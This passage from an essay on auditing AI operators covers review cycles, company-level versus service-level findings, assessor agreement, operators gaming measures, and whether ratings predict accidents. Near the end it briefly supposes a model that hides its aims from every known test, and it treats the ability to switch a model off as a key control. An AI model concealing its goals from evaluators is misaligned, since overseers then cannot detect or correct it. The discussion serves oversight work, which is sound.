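Findings about an organisation go out of date for different reasons from findings about a model. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automatic monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change daily. If a condition for the certificate's validity was no longer met, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower grade until the auditor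 had reviewed the change.

For the telephone company, a finding about change control might lapse if the number of reviewers falls below three or the number of changes passes 1,000 a year. A finding about the power to stop might lapse if the head of operations leaves. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Until then, an assessor can at least write down the limits they have in mind.

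### Should the finding cover the company or the service?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to prioritize assessing the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. For example, an auditor might approve the main product without examining a riskier internal model. Safe components can also be dangerous in combination, and a company may protect its public service well but leave its trained models open to theft.

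Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a defined service or decision process. The evaluator would record the version, the permitted uses, the people affected, the human controls, and anything left out of the review. A good result would not automatically apply to another group of users, another workflow or another country. A hospital or employer can't learn from a favorable report on the developer whether the AI system works in its own setting.

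The disagreement is partly about who will read the report. A reader worried about a stolen model or a dangerous internal experiment needs to know about the company, while a bank that wants to use an agent for loan applications needs to know about its own staff and the agent.

The capacity to remain safe belongs to an organisation, so Brundage and colleagues' approach is the better starting point for assessing it. But Kalkar and colleagues are right to distrust general verdicts, because a company can be careful in one department and careless in another. The telephone company's account team might test every change while its billing team tests none. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning was similarly uneven before the Hugging Face attack.

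The best finding would name the operator and list the teams and services the assessor sampled. Some arrangements, such as who briefs regulators after an accident, may be the same throughout the company, so the assessor could examine them once. Others, such as what a monitor covers, need checking for each service.

An operator that builds on another company's software may depend on that company for data about its own system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data when they asked. An operator that can't get such data for an auditor may not be able to get it in an emergency either, so the assessor should include the supplier in the drill.

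### Can two assessors agree?

Critics could object that an assessment of an organisation is only an opinion, because one assessor may find a safety team calm and another may find it complacent. The aviation tools reduce this problem by describing each level, but an assessor still has to decide whether a procedure is "effective" or only "operating".

It is possible to measure how much assessors agree. Suppose two people independently rate 40 features of an operator's safety management system, and each calls 28 of them effective. They give the same rating to 32 features, or 80%. But two people who each said "effective" 70% of the time at random would agree on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The usual correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

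(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52,

so they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That would be a weak basis for revoking a licence but a reasonable one for deciding where to look next. High agreement would not prove that the assessors were right, because they might share the same blind spots.

The more important findings should rest on things an assessor can count or time. Two assessors who disagree about an operator's culture can still agree that its staff missed 6 of 20 planted faults and took five hours to stop the agent. The assessor still has to use judgement in choosing the faults and the time limit, so it should publish those choices, at least after the test.

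Operators will also try to do well on whatever the assessor measures. This can be harmless, since an operator that rehearses stopping its agent gets better at stopping it. It becomes a problem when the measure improves but the ability doesn't, as when a company splits each learning review in two to raise the count. Random samples and varied drills make such cheating harder, but an operator could still put its best engineers on call in the month it expects the assessor to phone.

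### Do good ratings mean fewer accidents?

The most serious doubt is whether any of these ratings predict accidents. Hollnagel argues that a resilient organisation must be safe, because as more things go right, fewer go wrong. That holds only if the total number of things done stays the same. Suppose an operator's agents complete 1 million tasks with 100 failures one year and 10 million tasks with 500 failures the next. The failure rate has halved and many more tasks have gone right, but five times as many people may have suffered harm.

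Dekker and Tooma call their index a work in progress and support it mainly with legal duties and research on resilience. Those are good reasons to try it, but they do not show that companies with high scores have fewer accidents. The FDA likewise ended its Pre-Cert pilot without testing whether companies with better processes make safer devices.

Counting injuries, the traditional alternative, also has serious weaknesses. CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, analysed 17 years of data on recordable injuries, which American employers must log. It found that the injuries occurred almost entirely at random, and that a company's injury rate had no discernible association with deaths. It concluded that using the rate to compare companies or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

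Chance could dominate injury rates. A firm with 100 full-time workers might average one recordable injury a year. Even if its safety did not change, it would have none in about 37% of years and three or more in about 8%. A manager could win a bonus one year and lose it the next without doing anything differently. But even if injury rates fail as a measure, that is no evidence that ratings of an organisation's capacity work any better.

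Testing such ratings against serious AI accidents would be slow. Suppose 10% of poorly rated operators have a serious accident each year, compared with 5% of highly rated ones. A study would need about 430 operator-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With ten frontier developers in each group, the study would take 43 years.

Researchers could get a partial answer much sooner by testing ratings against smaller events. One team would rate a group of operators, and another team, without seeing the ratings, would plant faults at each. If highly rated operators caught 90% of the faults and poorly rated ones caught 60%, the ratings would have some predictive value. If both groups caught the same share, assessors could save money by dropping the ratings and planting faults instead. Neither result would settle whether the ratings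 predict rare disasters, which may have different causes from small failures.

### When nobody knows how to fix the problem

An operator could pass every test in the plan and still face a problem that no one can solve. *RAG*, another chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, concedes that an organisation may not always realise its potentials when it needs them. In AI the difficulty may also be scientific. Brundage and colleagues note that even a level 3 audit leaves uncertainty about unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. If a model can hide its aims from every known test, even excellent staff won't find them.

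As in the FDA's pilot, an assessor should examine both the system and the organisation. A capable operator that doesn't know how to repair a model can still recognise this and switch the model off.

The assessor should therefore ask what the operator would do if it could not correct a dangerous fault within a week, a month or a year. A useful answer specifies the fault, the deadline and the person who would withdraw the system. The telephone company could switch off its agent and return customers to human staff, if it still employs enough of them. An assessor can test this by asking the company to run for a day without the agent. If it can't, it has the authority to switch the agent off but little practical ability to do so.
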